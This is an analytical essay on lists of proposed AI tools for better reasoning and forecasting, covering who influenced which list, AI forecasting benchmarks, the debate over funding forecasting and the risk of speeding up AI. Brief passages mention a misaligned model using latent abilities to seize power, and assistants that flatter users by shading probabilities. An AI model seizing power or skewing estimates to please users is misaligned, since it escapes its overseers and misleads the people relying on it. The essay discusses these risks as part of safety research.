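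The tests for a good project conflict in places. 80,000 Hours prefers work that the market neglects, while Coefficient Giving favoured applicants who had evidence of demand from important decision-makers. A project can satisfy both if officials want it but nobody can make much money from it, which is true of some forecasting for governments but not of forecasting for traders.

Finnveden's August list also called for "ambitious" assistance, meaning AI that does a large amount of intellectual work in a way that could grow. This requirement rules out many later proposals. A tool that automatically finds and combines medical trials would be too narrow, because even automating that task perfectly would not speed up strategic thinking much. Forethought's button for checking a single citation and its plug-in that warns people before they send an angry email are too small by the same standard. Forethought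 would answer that small products teach their builders what people want. Both views are reasonable, but they would lead a funder to back different teams under the same heading.

The lists also differ on how much weight to give misuse. Coefficient Giving tried to avoid encouraging abilities useful for deception or for acting independently. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* goes further and supports only carefully chosen versions of each tool, since better coordination could also help price-fixers, criminal gangs and people plotting a coup. Forethought says it doesn't yet know which versions are best.

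### Who advised whom

Much of the early agreement traces back to Carl Shulman, a researcher who has discussed government and society after advanced AI on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Three of the ten lists credit him. Finnveden thanked Shulman for many of the ideas in his January 2024 list for Forethought, and wrote in August that the new piece also owed Shulman many ideas. Todd (2024) also thanked Shulman in *Project idea*, the forum version of his pitch to entrepreneurs.

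Finnveden himself influenced later lists. Coefficient Giving's request was written mainly by Benjamin Tereick and Javier Prieto, who acknowledged "substantial input" from him and thanked Gooen and Owen Cotton-Barratt for discussions and suggestions. Cotton-Barratt had co-written *Truthful AI* with Finnveden and prepared *Hackathon categories* with Douglas and Goldhaber. He is also the first author of Forethought's 2026 series, whose acknowledgements name Finnveden, Gooen, Douglas, Goldhaber and Owain Evans, the lead author of *Truthful AI*.

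The hackathon had another link to this group. Austin Chen of Manifund recalled that "Andreas" first approached him about doing more for the field. This was presumably Andreas Stuhlmüller of Elicit, which co-hosted the hackathon. Forethought later thanked Stuhlmüller too.

80,000 Hours says its profile "draws extensively" on Forethought's 2025 list, and it thanks Lizka Vaintrob and Rose Hadshar, among others. LessWrong's *AI for Epistemics / AI for Human Reasoning* page lists both as co-authors, with Cotton-Barratt and Oliver Sourbut, of Forethought's article on tools for individuals. 80,000 Hours also refers readers to Finnveden's and Forethought's lists for specific ideas.

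Acknowledgements show that people were in contact, but they rarely show which ideas passed between them. The lists themselves give better clues. All six example tools in the 80,000 Hours profile have a counterpart in Forethought's 2025 list:

| Forethought, 2025 | 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|
| Forecasting tools | Forecasting systems |
| AI for collective epistemics | Fact-checkers |
| AI for philosophy | Tools for moral progress |
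| Negotiation tools | Negotiation tools |
| Treaty verification and enforcement | Verification systems |
| Structured transparency | Structured transparency |

The first two clusters of Forethought's list contain exactly these six entries. 80,000 Hours endorsed them after adding its own discussion of the risks, but it clearly didn't arrive at them independently.

"Community notes for everything" has a similar history, with three appearances that are all connected to Cotton-Barratt. The hackathon document and Forethought's 2026 series use the same name for it, and Cotton-Barratt worked on both. Coefficient Giving, which had consulted Cotton-Barratt, said that extending Community Notes to other settings seemed promising. The hackathon's "pedantry metrics" also appear in the series, as a "pedantic mode".

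Finnveden helped with Coefficient Giving's request, but it leaves out philosophy, a government agency and persuasion laws, which were in his January list, so Tereick and Prieto must have made some of the choices themselves.

### What the agreement is evidence of

Copied endorsements are weaker evidence than independent ones, just as three newspapers relying on one survey count as one report. The lists are less clear-cut, because an author who hears an idea from an adviser can still reject it.

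Suppose that 20% of the ideas people consider in this field are worth building, so the odds that any one idea is good are 1 to 4. A knowledgeable person would think of and propose 60% of the good ideas but only 20% of the bad ones, so a proposal from that person triples the odds that the idea is good. Now suppose that one idea appears on five lists.

| How the idea reached the five lists | Odds multiplied by | Chance that it is worth building |
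|---|---|---|
| Five authors thought of it separately | 3⁵ = 243 | 98% |
| One adviser proposed it, and all five copied it | 3 | 43% |
| One adviser proposed it, and all five judged it before accepting | 3 × 1.6⁵ ≈ 31 | 89% |

In the last row, each author accepts 80% of the good ideas they hear and 50% of the bad ones, which multiplies the odds by 1.6 each time. An idea that appears on five lists because they copied it is more likely bad than good. If each author checked the idea before listing it, the result is much closer to independent agreement, though the 89% is right only if the authors don't all make the same mistakes. People who share a view of AI's dangers and read the same forum posts probably share some mistakes too.

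The real lists fall somewhere between the last two rows. 80,000 Hours is close to the copying case in its choice of tools. Coefficient Giving is closer to the judging case, because it dropped several of its adviser's ideas and planned to spend millions of dollars on the rest.

Support for claim-checking looks weaker once related lists are grouped. Its five filled circles come from at most three separate sources: Cotton-Barratt's two lists, Forethought's 2025 list with the 80,000 Hours profile based on it, and Coefficient Giving. Even those three aren't fully separate, because Coefficient Giving consulted Cotton-Barratt and Forethought published two of the lists. Tests of AI systems have slightly stronger support, because Gooen proposed them too, and his disagreement with the others about how much to emphasise truthfulness shows that he had at least thought about the idea.

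Forecasting has the strongest support, and some of it comes from outside the circle that produced these lists. Before most of the lists appeared, academic researchers had built AI forecasters, and the forecasting platform Metaculus was running competitions for bots. The separation is incomplete, since Coefficient Giving paid FutureSearch to develop forecasting evaluations, according to Finnveden. Researchers who build forecasters also mainly show that the technology can work, not that it would prevent a catastrophe.

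The lists would partly agree even if their authors had never spoken to each other, because anyone listing AI tools for finding the truth will think of predicting events and checking facts. The definition of a project list used here also increases the agreement by admitting only lists from longtermist and AI safety researchers and their funders. A survey of newspaper editors or civil servants might produce different ideas.

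However, the advisers may agree because they have thought about the subject for years and the ideas are good. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden were working on AI truthfulness by 2021, and Gooen founded an institute for research on uncertainty. An author who refused to consult them in order to stay independent would probably have written a worse list. Consultation may also have eliminated bad ideas before publication, but there is no way to count them.

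The arithmetic supports the reply up to a point, since expertise can make up for a lack of independence. If one outstanding adviser is twelve times as likely to propose a good idea as a bad one, a single proposal raises the chance that the idea is good from 20% to 75%. Proposals from two independent, ordinary advisers would raise it only to 69%.

But people become that reliable mainly by finding out when they were wrong, and these advisers have had few chances to do so. When most of the lists came out, hardly anyone had used the proposed tools for a decision about advanced AI. So the advisers' experience is a better guide to what developers could build than to what would help. I think their agreement justifies trying forecasting and epistemic evaluations early, but the number of circles in a row adds little to the reasons in the lists.

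Coefficient Giving's applicants could have provided more independent evidence. The funder expected some strong proposals from people who disagreed with it about catastrophic risks, and said it wouldn't be surprised if its examples left out some of the best reasoning projects. If those applicants had proposed the same tools, that would have been more convincing than another list from the same advisers.

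## Whether better forecasts change decisions

Forecasting is the most common idea on the lists, and the argument for it assumes that more accurate forecasts lead to better decisions. But a forecast can become much more accurate without changing a decision. Suppose a minister will back a law on outside safety tests if it has at least a 30% chance of preventing a serious accident. The minister's staff put the chance at 50%, and a better forecaster puts it at 70%. The minister backs the law either way. The better forecast would change the decision only if it were below 30% and the minister saw it in time and believed it.

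A forecast changes a decision only if all these conditions hold, so their probabilities multiply. If forecasts arrive in time for half of an office's decisions, officials believe them in half of those cases, and the forecasts cross the threshold for changing the decision in a fifth of the remaining cases, then forecasts change 5% of decisions. There is now strong evidence that AI forecasters are accurate, but very little evidence about the later steps.

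### How accurate AI forecasters are

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of forecasting accuracy. Its report *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, writes subquestions, searches for recent information and has several models make forecasts. Another model then analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

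*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports that, as of the autumn, the typical superforecaster had 68.9 points and the best AI systems had 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models with no special tuning scored just over 61. A forecaster who is always certain and always right would score 100, and one who always says 50% would score 50, so even the typical superforecaster is closer to the score for always saying 50% than to a perfect score. These two benchmarks fit the formula 100 × (1 − √Brier score), which would make 68.9 equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.097, and 62.8 to about 0.138.

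"Statistically indistinguishable" means only that the data can't rule out equal accuracy. If Cassi AI's system were as accurate as the superforecasters, it would fall at least this far behind them by chance about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure is around 15%.

A bigger problem is that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions. The Institute adjusts for how hard each set was, but accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that AI systems that keep improving are being compared with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. The Institute planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn of 2026.

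ForecastBench also uses two kinds of question. Software generates "dataset questions" from sources such as share prices and economic statistics, which favours systems that can look up a lot of data. "Market questions" come from prediction platforms and depend more on judgement about one-off events, so the Institute thought it significant when Cassi AI's system outranked the superforecasters on these too. However, forecasters receive the current market price with each market question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August would have scored better by copying that price, and that none had clearly beaten it after a correction for the number of comparisons. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it, but their similar scores may partly reflect the price they both started from.

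Metaculus, the forecasting platform, runs a cleaner comparison. Its professional forecasters, or "Pros", answer the same questions as the bots during the same tournament, and the bots can't see the Pros' answers. Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten Pros into one team and those of the ten best bots into another. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's scores so far:

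| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of zero would mean that the teams did equally well. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. A score of −20 is therefore like giving the right answer 57% when the Pros gave it 70%, and the summer score is like giving it 69.8%.

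The summer result was a near-tie, but Wilson's statistical test implies a margin of error of about six points in either direction. The best individual forecasters were also still people, with four of the ten Pros beating every bot, down from nine in the spring.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* raises another objection, that ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, whereas Good Judgment's clients often need a range of possible values and the reasons behind it. The Metaculus results partly answer this. In the spring tournament, Metaculus found that the bots did slightly worse than the Pros on yes-or-no questions but better on numerical ones, though there were only 21 numerical questions. Like ForecastBench, the tournament did not measure the reasons behind the forecasts.

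Coefficient Giving wrote in its request for proposals that leading models might forecast as well as superforecasters before 2030, even without special software. That prediction now looks cautious. In a survey published in February 2026, superforecasters' median answer was that AI would beat their ForecastBench score by 2028 (Good Judgment, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*). Five months later, specialised systems had roughly caught up with superforecasters. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimated that general-purpose models were only about six months behind the specialised ones.

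### Forecasts about AI and its regulation

The lists are mainly meant to improve decisions about AI, a subject on which good forecasters have done badly. In October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that people would have done quite well by assuming that whatever company leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

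Todd also scored his own forecasts. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, would arrive by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing company leaders' hype, but he now thinks he underestimated progress. He was right that the main drivers of progress would keep working, but his figures for AI's abilities at the end of 2026, which assumed that the trend would continue, were too low.

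AI forecasters have made the same mistake. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, before the end of the year. AI has since solved one. Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, so this miss alone would mean little. It is more worrying because forecasters kept missing in the same direction.

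Some evidence points the other way. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey that asked people to forecast AI test scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Respondents were further off on a test of simple computer tasks (the forecast was 60% and the result 72.6%), and they underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics that 169 people answered in 2022. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. The experts' lead in Todd's comparison may therefore be specific to AI, or to a period of unusually fast progress.

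The forecasts Todd scored are also not independent, because faster progress than expected would make many of them wrong together. His comparison is therefore weak evidence that superforecasters are poor forecasters in general. But a minister deciding whether to act this year or next needs to know the speed of AI progress, and matching superforecasters is a low standard if they misjudged it more than the other groups did. Shifting every forecast towards faster progress would have improved accuracy over those 18 months, but would reduce it if progress slowed.

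Ministers also need to know what a policy would do, which calls for conditional forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on these about a year before Alexander wrote, and they did much worse than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters at conditional forecasting, and the Institute is preparing a new test.

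AI could eventually have an advantage here because it can make very many forecasts. A frightening accident might prompt parliament to pass the law, so a forecaster could give separate estimates for four cases, with and without the law and with and without a recent accident. Comparing cases that differ only in the law removes the distortion caused by the accident. Ten yes-or-no factors would produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for software. At least one company does something like this, but no study shows how well it works. An important factor that nobody thought of would still distort the answer.

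### The argument against funding forecasting

In 2026, a forecaster who had once held first place on the prediction site Manifold for about a year made a broader criticism in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calling forecasting overrated and urging effective altruists to stop funding it. Effective altruists try to find the ways of doing good that achieve the most for the money, and many longtermists belong to the movement.

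The essay estimates that forecasting has received nearly $100 million and thousands of years of people's time, and argues that the results should be visible by now. Money for animal welfare has moved hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, and the Against Malaria Foundation has saved about 200,000 lives. The critic could find no comparable case in which a forecast had demonstrably improved an important decision.

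The critic argues that this happens because people who like forecasting ask how it could improve decisions, much as cryptocurrency enthusiasts look for uses for a blockchain, when they should start with a problem and look for the best tool. The critic also argues that if forecasts were really valuable, funders would spend most of the money on teams that answer important questions, but they have paid for platforms and software instead. The usual defence, that donors should make risky bets because a few will succeed spectacularly, also requires donors to drop the bets that fail. The critic thinks forecasting has survived because it is fun, has become part of the movement's culture, and makes people feel they are improving the world's knowledge when they move a market from 57% to 53%.

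Malaria nets are a hard comparison for any research, since the benefits of even a good think tank are difficult to trace. The point about platforms is stronger, and it also applies to most of the proposals in the lists, which would produce tools and leave someone else to find decisions to use them for. Cheap AI forecasts weaken the objection about cost, but not the complaint that nobody acts on the results.

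### The replies

The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied, sharing many of the concerns and conceding that forecasting research had had far less impact than its supporters hoped. But the chief executive said the Institute had informed AI companies' policies on when a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards, and had advised senior US national security officials, though most of the details are confidential.

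In one public example, participants in the Institute's 2022 tournament predicted that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing tests, and that this would do little to settle disagreements about AI's effects. The prediction partly inspired Coefficient Giving to offer grants for better tests, and its announcement cites the tournament. Forecasts affected a decision here, but under favourable conditions, because the funder already believed in forecasting. Nobody has shown that the resulting grants were better than the ones it would otherwise have made.

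Several people were unconvinced. The critic replied that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should assume that they overrate it. Another participant objected that the defence contained almost nothing besides the AI examples, and that it assumed the influence was good. A third suspected the influence was harmful. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at only about 1%. This commenter considered that absurdly low and thought advice based on their views might have weakened companies' safety policies. The chief executive responded that the work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and experts largely agree.

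That exchange exposes a weakness in counting citations and meetings as success. If the forecasts are wrong, more influence makes things worse.

The most concrete use, choosing how many people to include in an economics experiment, came from a researcher connected with the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results. The right number depends on how large an effect the economists expect, and halving the expected effect roughly quadruples the number needed. A good forecast could therefore keep them from running an expensive study that is too small to detect the effect, or from paying for thousands of unnecessary participants. The researcher's team had just updated a working paper to demonstrate this use.

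The same researcher knew of large institutions that wanted forecasts, but expected the vast majority of interested organisations to do nothing substantive with the forecasts. They knew of no randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions, and were planning one.

### Why officials might listen to AI

In his August 2024 list for Forethought, Finnveden guessed that forecasting never caught on among people because putting probabilities on important questions and tracking their accuracy is useful, but not enough for an outsider who does it to outcompete an experienced professional who doesn't. On this account, the practice could spread only if existing professions changed their culture, which is slow.

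He thought AI would face less resistance. AI developers already measure their systems with numbers, so nobody has to persuade an AI system to state probabilities and be scored on them. And once AI has many other advantages over human experts, organisations will have strong reasons to use it, and they will get its forecasts too.

The second reason depends on competition. A trading firm that ignores a better forecast loses money to one that doesn't, and AI forecasters have spread quickly in that business. Astral Codex Ten reports that one founder claimed to have turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. A ministry that ignores a good forecast may never learn that this was a mistake, and no rival ministry will replace it. If Finnveden's explanation is right, AI companies are therefore more likely than governments to adopt better forecasts. Alexander adds that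 people in AI safety are much easier to persuade than politicians. People in AI safety make grants and give policy advice, so they could quickly use good forecasts about AI, but the forecasts have been least reliable on that subject.

Even officials who accept AI forecasts may lose the benefits of making forecasts themselves. Harford argues that much of the value of forecasting comes from doing it, because a good exercise makes experts and decision-makers think through possible futures together. He cites a finding by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes that people who take part in forecasting tournaments become less politically polarised.

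### What happened to the Forecasting Fund

During this debate, Coefficient Giving scaled back its planned $8–10 million of grants for these tools, the largest sum offered in any of the lists. It closed applications on 7 February 2026. On 25 February it announced the end of its Forecasting Fund and said it expected to support fewer proposals than planned.

The fund became inactive on 30 March. Coefficient Giving says it continues to make "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. In its notices, it doesn't give a reason for the closure or say how many of the proposals received money.

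The closure is poor evidence about whether the ideas are good. The funder may have come to agree with the critics, or it may have decided that AI forecasting belongs with its other AI work. Its continuing grants suggest that it has not given up on forecasting altogether.

Another funder, EA Funds, has since named forecasting as a supporting field for the Transformative AI Fund it is starting, which will back early-stage projects, mainly in technical safety and governance. The fund will start with about $1 million in total, the most that Coefficient Giving expected to pay for a typical single project.

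### A trial that measures decisions

The obvious trial would give officials AI forecasts for a random half of their decisions and compare the results. It would probably fail to detect a benefit even if there was one. If half of an office's projects normally succeed, researchers would need about 1,560 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 55%. If forecasts change only 5% of decisions, as in the earlier example, that five-point rise is the most they could achieve, and only if every change turned a failure into a success.

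A better trial would concentrate on the decisions that forecasts change. It would suit a large funder that often has to choose between two teams for the same job, and can check later whether the job was done. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers already forecast the results of their grants, so the extra work might be modest. The trial could run like this:

1. Staff choose a team and record the choice.
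2. They see an AI forecast of how likely each team is to succeed, then choose again.
3. If they change their minds, a coin toss decides which of the two choices goes ahead.
4. Someone who doesn't know how the team was chosen judges whether it succeeded.

If 5% of 3,000 decisions changed, there would be 150 coin tosses, or about 75 projects on each side. That would be enough to detect a rise in the success rate from 50% to about 72% among those projects. Averaged over all 3,000 decisions, the rise would be only 1.1 percentage points, which the simpler trial would almost certainly miss.

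People may also change their minds just because someone asks them twice. Some staff should therefore see the same evidence without probabilities. Others should make their own forecasts, to test Harford's point about the value of the process. If staff almost never changed their choices after seeing a forecast, the critic would be right about that office, however well AI does on ForecastBench.

Results from routine grants might not apply to a decision about advanced AI that a government makes once, under pressure. The Forecasting Research Institute tests causal forecasts in Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. Researchers could also use the game to test whether forecasts improve decisions, by starting all players from the same position, giving forecasts to only some of them, and comparing how well they do.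 Freeciv players face rivals, deadlines and irreversible choices, which are mostly absent when a funder chooses between two teams. However, players know the rules of the game far better than any minister knows how the real world works.

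## Whether AI companies will build these tools anyway

Even an AI forecasting tool that improves decisions may add little if something equally good was about to appear. Suppose a small team spends a year and $500,000 building one for ministers, and three months later a new general-purpose model forecasts just as well, or Google adds the same feature to an assistant the ministry already uses. The team's work has then given the ministers good forecasts only three months sooner.

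### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the AI researcher Rich Sutton concluded from 70 years of research in the field that general methods that use a lot of computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Adding expert knowledge to a program always helps at first. But computing power keeps getting cheaper, and in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, a simpler program that uses far more of it does better. Many chess researchers had tried to build an understanding of the game into their programs, and were dismayed when a program that relied on massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. Sutton also gives speech recognition and computer vision as examples.

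The developers of a forecasting tool could easily repeat this mistake by writing software that takes a model through the steps good forecasters follow, first asking how often similar events happen and then adjusting for the details. In his August 2024 list for Forethought, Finnveden expected future forecasting systems to look up how often similar events happen only when it was useful, rather than follow a fixed sequence.

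He therefore proposed two tests for whether a project's benefits will last. More computing power should not be enough to solve the problem, and industry should not already have strong reasons to solve it. Building AI agents that can work for longer would help forecasters a lot, but it fails the second test because companies want such agents anyway.

The answers below are rough judgements about six kinds of work related to the lists.

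| Work | Will more computing power solve it? | Does industry have a reason to do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps for an AI forecaster | Probably | Yes, for trading |
| Stopping AI systems from inventing citations | Largely | Yes, because customers notice |
| Writing forecasting questions automatically | No, but it makes the method more productive | Some, for training models |
| Dating old web pages for past-casting | Partly | Little |
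| Measuring subtle sycophancy | No | Little, if users enjoy it |
| Testing which AI arguments mislead people | No, because it needs human participants | Some |

Finnveden saw some value even in work that fails the tests. People who do it learn skills they can use on later models, and an early demonstration might persuade governments and AI companies to prepare. He was only moderately convinced by the second benefit, since people may judge AI by their general impression of how clever it is and give little weight to a forecasting demonstration.

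### What a six-month lead is worth

Forethought argues that even if a tool is later overtaken, a short lead can be enough to get it in place before the danger arrives, because AI can become much more capable within a few months when it is improving quickly.

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes three ways such a lead could shrink. Companies may have taken the best opportunities already. A charity's investment may displace work that a company would have done, so progress returns to its old path when the charity stops paying. Automation may later make the tool trivial to copy. Forethought still thinks a lead is worth having if it comes at a crucial time or if early progress speeds up later progress.

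Suppose that in January 2027 a non-profit releases a tool that forecasts the effects of the law on outside safety tests, and that an AI company will release an equally good one in July 2027 whatever the non-profit does.

| Month of the vote | Tool available without the non-profit | Tool available with it | Value of the six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | None | None | None |
| April 2027 | None | The non-profit's | Possibly large |
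| October 2027 | The company's | Both | Small, mainly extra practice |

The lead is also shorter if the ministry takes five months to approve software from a new supplier but already has a contract with the company. The minister can then use the non-profit's tool from June and the company's from July, so the lead is one month and neither tool is available in April. If the vote is equally likely to fall in any month from 2027 to 2029, the chance that it falls within the lead is one in six for a six-month lead and one in 36 for a one-month lead. The non-profit would have gained more by starting the approval process earlier than by improving its software.

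80,000 Hours expects general models to become excellent at these tasks eventually, but perhaps only once artificial general intelligence has arrived, which could be too late to avoid a catastrophe. It adds that a project that loses its lead may still have attracted investment or built up knowledge that helps the next tool arrive sooner. This is plausible but hard to check, and the same could be said of almost any failed project.

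### What companies have reason to leave out

AI companies already provide some of what the lists ask for. The "deep research" tools from OpenAI and Google DeepMind turn large amounts of information into coherent conclusions, and do much of the evidence-gathering that a fact-checker or forecaster needs. Companies also offer built-in web search, and general models already analyse arguments fairly well. 80,000 Hours mentions the deep research tools to show that better decision tools are within reach, but they are equally good evidence that companies will build some decision tools unprompted.

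Coefficient Giving expected this and tried to fund what companies would leave out. It predicted that companies would reduce gross factual errors and that AI research assistants would generally stop making up academic papers and court cases. It was more worried about subtle errors and biases that don't hurt sales. An assistant that invents a study embarrasses the ministry, which may cancel the contract. If the assistant raises its estimate of the law's chances from 60% to 70% because the minister supports the law, nobody is likely to complain.

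The MASK benchmark supports this prediction, since larger models were more accurate on it but not more honest. Incentives vary between customers, though. A trader loses money on a flattering forecast, so has good reason to switch to a blunter system. 80,000 Hours expects the market to produce forecasting tools for finance, but sees much less commercial pressure to build tools that forecast other things or help people reason about ethics.

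Todd instead suggested building something that gets more useful as AI improves. A research service can switch to each new model and offer better work at a lower price. Its competitors can switch too, so the service also needs an advantage that doesn't come with the model, such as a good reputation or private data.

In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought argues that once AI systems do most research and development, anyone willing to spend enough on computing power could build strong tools quickly. Data, adoption and trust would then be harder to obtain than software. Forethought suggests starting now to collect examples of wise decisions or record researchers' internal discussions, because faster AI may not speed up this work much. These projects do better on Finnveden's tests than most of the finished products on the lists.

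### Specialised forecasters against general models

Forecasting tournaments provide the best evidence on whether specialised software can stay ahead of general-purpose models, and in early 2025 it often couldn't. Metaculus ran a bot tournament from January to March, and its own bot won using a single prompt, OpenAI's o1 model and template code that every competitor could copy. Most competitors used cheaper models. Another bot fell from 4th in the third quarter of 2024 to 17th in the fourth, and then to 44th, second to last, in this tournament.

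Metaculus found much the same in the following quarter. Its own bots did one internet search, ran a simple prompt five times and combined the forecasts. They still performed well enough that Metaculus concluded the model mattered more than the scaffolding.

By autumn 2025, Metaculus had surveyed 39 developers and concluded that scaffolding makes a much larger difference when everyone uses frontier models, the most capable available. This is compatible with the earlier finding. The models largely determine the ranking when some bots run on much better ones than others, so the rest of the software matters more when all the models are good.

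It is less clear which scaffolding helps. After studying 48 bots from its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus advised developers to work more on research features, such as reading web pages, than on reasoning features. It warned that some findings might be noise. For example, using a GPT-5 model correlated with performance at 0.26, which could easily be chance with only 48 bots. Metaculus also ran eleven bots on the same model with different search set-ups, and they scored about the same.

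*LEAP* (2026) ran a cleaner experiment, keeping the model fixed and changing only the method. Its method elicits likelihoods from a model and combines them into a forecast. Compared with a plain agent, it raised scores on FutureX, a forecasting benchmark, by 3.6 to 18.1 points across five models. It also helped when the researchers added it to four existing agent programs. However, the Brier score, which measures the accuracy of probabilities, improved clearly for only three of the five models. A method can therefore pick the right answer more often without producing better probabilities, which the minister needs to decide whether a risk is worth taking.

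Scaffolding can improve today's models, but next year's models may outperform them without it. Alexander estimated that general-purpose models were about six months behind specialised forecasters, which suggests that a specialised system has roughly the same lead as the non-profit in the example, unless its developers keep improving it. The gap may be smaller among the best systems. Lightning Rod reported that its forecaster Foresight-v3, Cassi AI's system and Google's general-purpose Gemini were all statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. Lightning Rod has an interest in promoting its own result, but not in exaggerating Gemini's.

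Small teams can at least compete. Seven of the top ten bot makers in spring 2026 were hobbyists, according to Metaculus. This is encouraging for a non-profit with little money, though it also means rivals can catch up cheaply.

Some specialised software could remain useful even after newer models match its accuracy. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) presents a system that records a starting probability, the factors that changed it and the evidence for each. The system combines the starting probability and the factors as odds. For example, if laws like the minister's pass 20% of the time, the starting odds are 1 to 4. If the government's large majority triples those odds, they become 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%. A newer model might reach 43% without these steps, but the minister could still use the record to question whether the majority should triple the odds.

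These comparisons are all about forecasting. They are poor evidence about fact-checkers and argument analysers, where "better" is harder to measure.

### An institute that stopped building

Gooen (2026) announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* on 19 June that the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute would stop developing new software and doing new research. He had started it in 2019 and had done most of the work himself for the past year. He felt constrained by compute budgets, had become more concerned that transformative AI might arrive soon, and had an offer to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. He accepted the offer because he decided that the job had a higher expected value than continuing at QURI.

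The institute has enough money for at least four years of basic maintenance, according to *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*. Guesstimate, Squiggle Hub and RoastMyPost will keep running, but two older projects that had already stopped working will close. In the comments, Gooen said that raising money had been hard, and that the FTX Future Fund and Coefficient Giving's forecasting fund had closed fairly quickly. He also doubted that Squiggle, the institute's programming language for calculating with probabilities, could support a large company now that language models are much more powerful.

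Only that last remark directly supports the worry about being overtaken. The others are about money, computing power and how Gooen thought he could best use his time. His decision also shows a gap in Todd's advice. RoastMyPost will benefit from better models only if somebody connects them to it and checks the results, and the institute no longer has any full-time staff.

Finnveden's proposal for teams inside AI companies would solve the shortage of computing power. Such a team could also plan around unreleased models and work closely with the people who use its forecasts. Finnveden's main concern in 2024 was that the models might not be good enough, or might need a lot of tedious work that wouldn't carry over to later models. He also suggested that an outside team could consult AI companies, so that the companies' staff would want to take over the work if outsiders could no longer compete.

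Gooen's new job is in AI safety, so it may not be an example of this. Company teams are also better suited to giving advice than to exposing profitable faults in their employer's products. Forethought sensibly suggests that organisations with less money but better incentives publish evaluations of the tools that richer ones build.

### Whether the projects speed up dangerous AI

Some people have the opposite worry, that these projects will make a difference by making dangerous AI arrive sooner. In a January 2024 list for Forethought, Finnveden distinguishes giving a model new abilities from drawing out "latent" ones it already has. For example, a model may have learned the warning signs of war from history books but fail to use them when asked only for a probability. A prompt that makes it look for those signs draws out an existing ability, while training it on much more data may create new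 ones.

Finnveden felt much better about drawing out models' existing abilities. A misaligned model could probably use its latent abilities to seize power, even if its developers had never managed to use them. Drawing out these abilities shows developers what the model can do and lets them use those abilities to supervise AI.

His August list for Forethought therefore includes research on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report the information it has even when nobody can directly reward it for honesty. It also includes scalable oversight, in which people use AI to help check systems more capable than themselves.

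He also recommended against studying how to train models on synthetic text, even though his longest-range past-casting would depend on it. He thought the results would be very useful for AI capabilities in general, and that other researchers would explore the subject anyway.

The distinction between drawing out a model's existing abilities and teaching it new ones is useful but hard to apply. Training a model on resolved forecasting questions may do both. Finnveden expected such work to have both effects, and was not fully confident that it would leave models with fewer hidden abilities overall. Drawing out an ability also makes it available to anyone who wants to misuse it.

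Coefficient Giving acknowledged that its grants might produce useful training data or encourage developers to chase benchmark scores. It still expected the net effect to be positive, because the sums were modest and the projects focused on particular tasks instead of fundamental improvements to models. Its planned $10 million would be a thousandth of a $10 billion investment in general AI. According to 80,000 Hours, a small sum can still make a much larger difference to these tools than to general AI, because only a handful of projects are building them. This argument is reasonable for a fact-checker or a user interface, but less so for a dataset that every AI company can use.

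Forethought considers each application separately. A negotiation tool might bring transformative AI closer by adding to the excitement about AI, or delay it by drawing talented people away from other AI work, but either effect is likely to be tiny. Automating research in one field could have a larger effect, because the methods may help automate research in others. In that case, developers should weigh the benefit of having the application sooner against the disadvantage of having less time to prepare.

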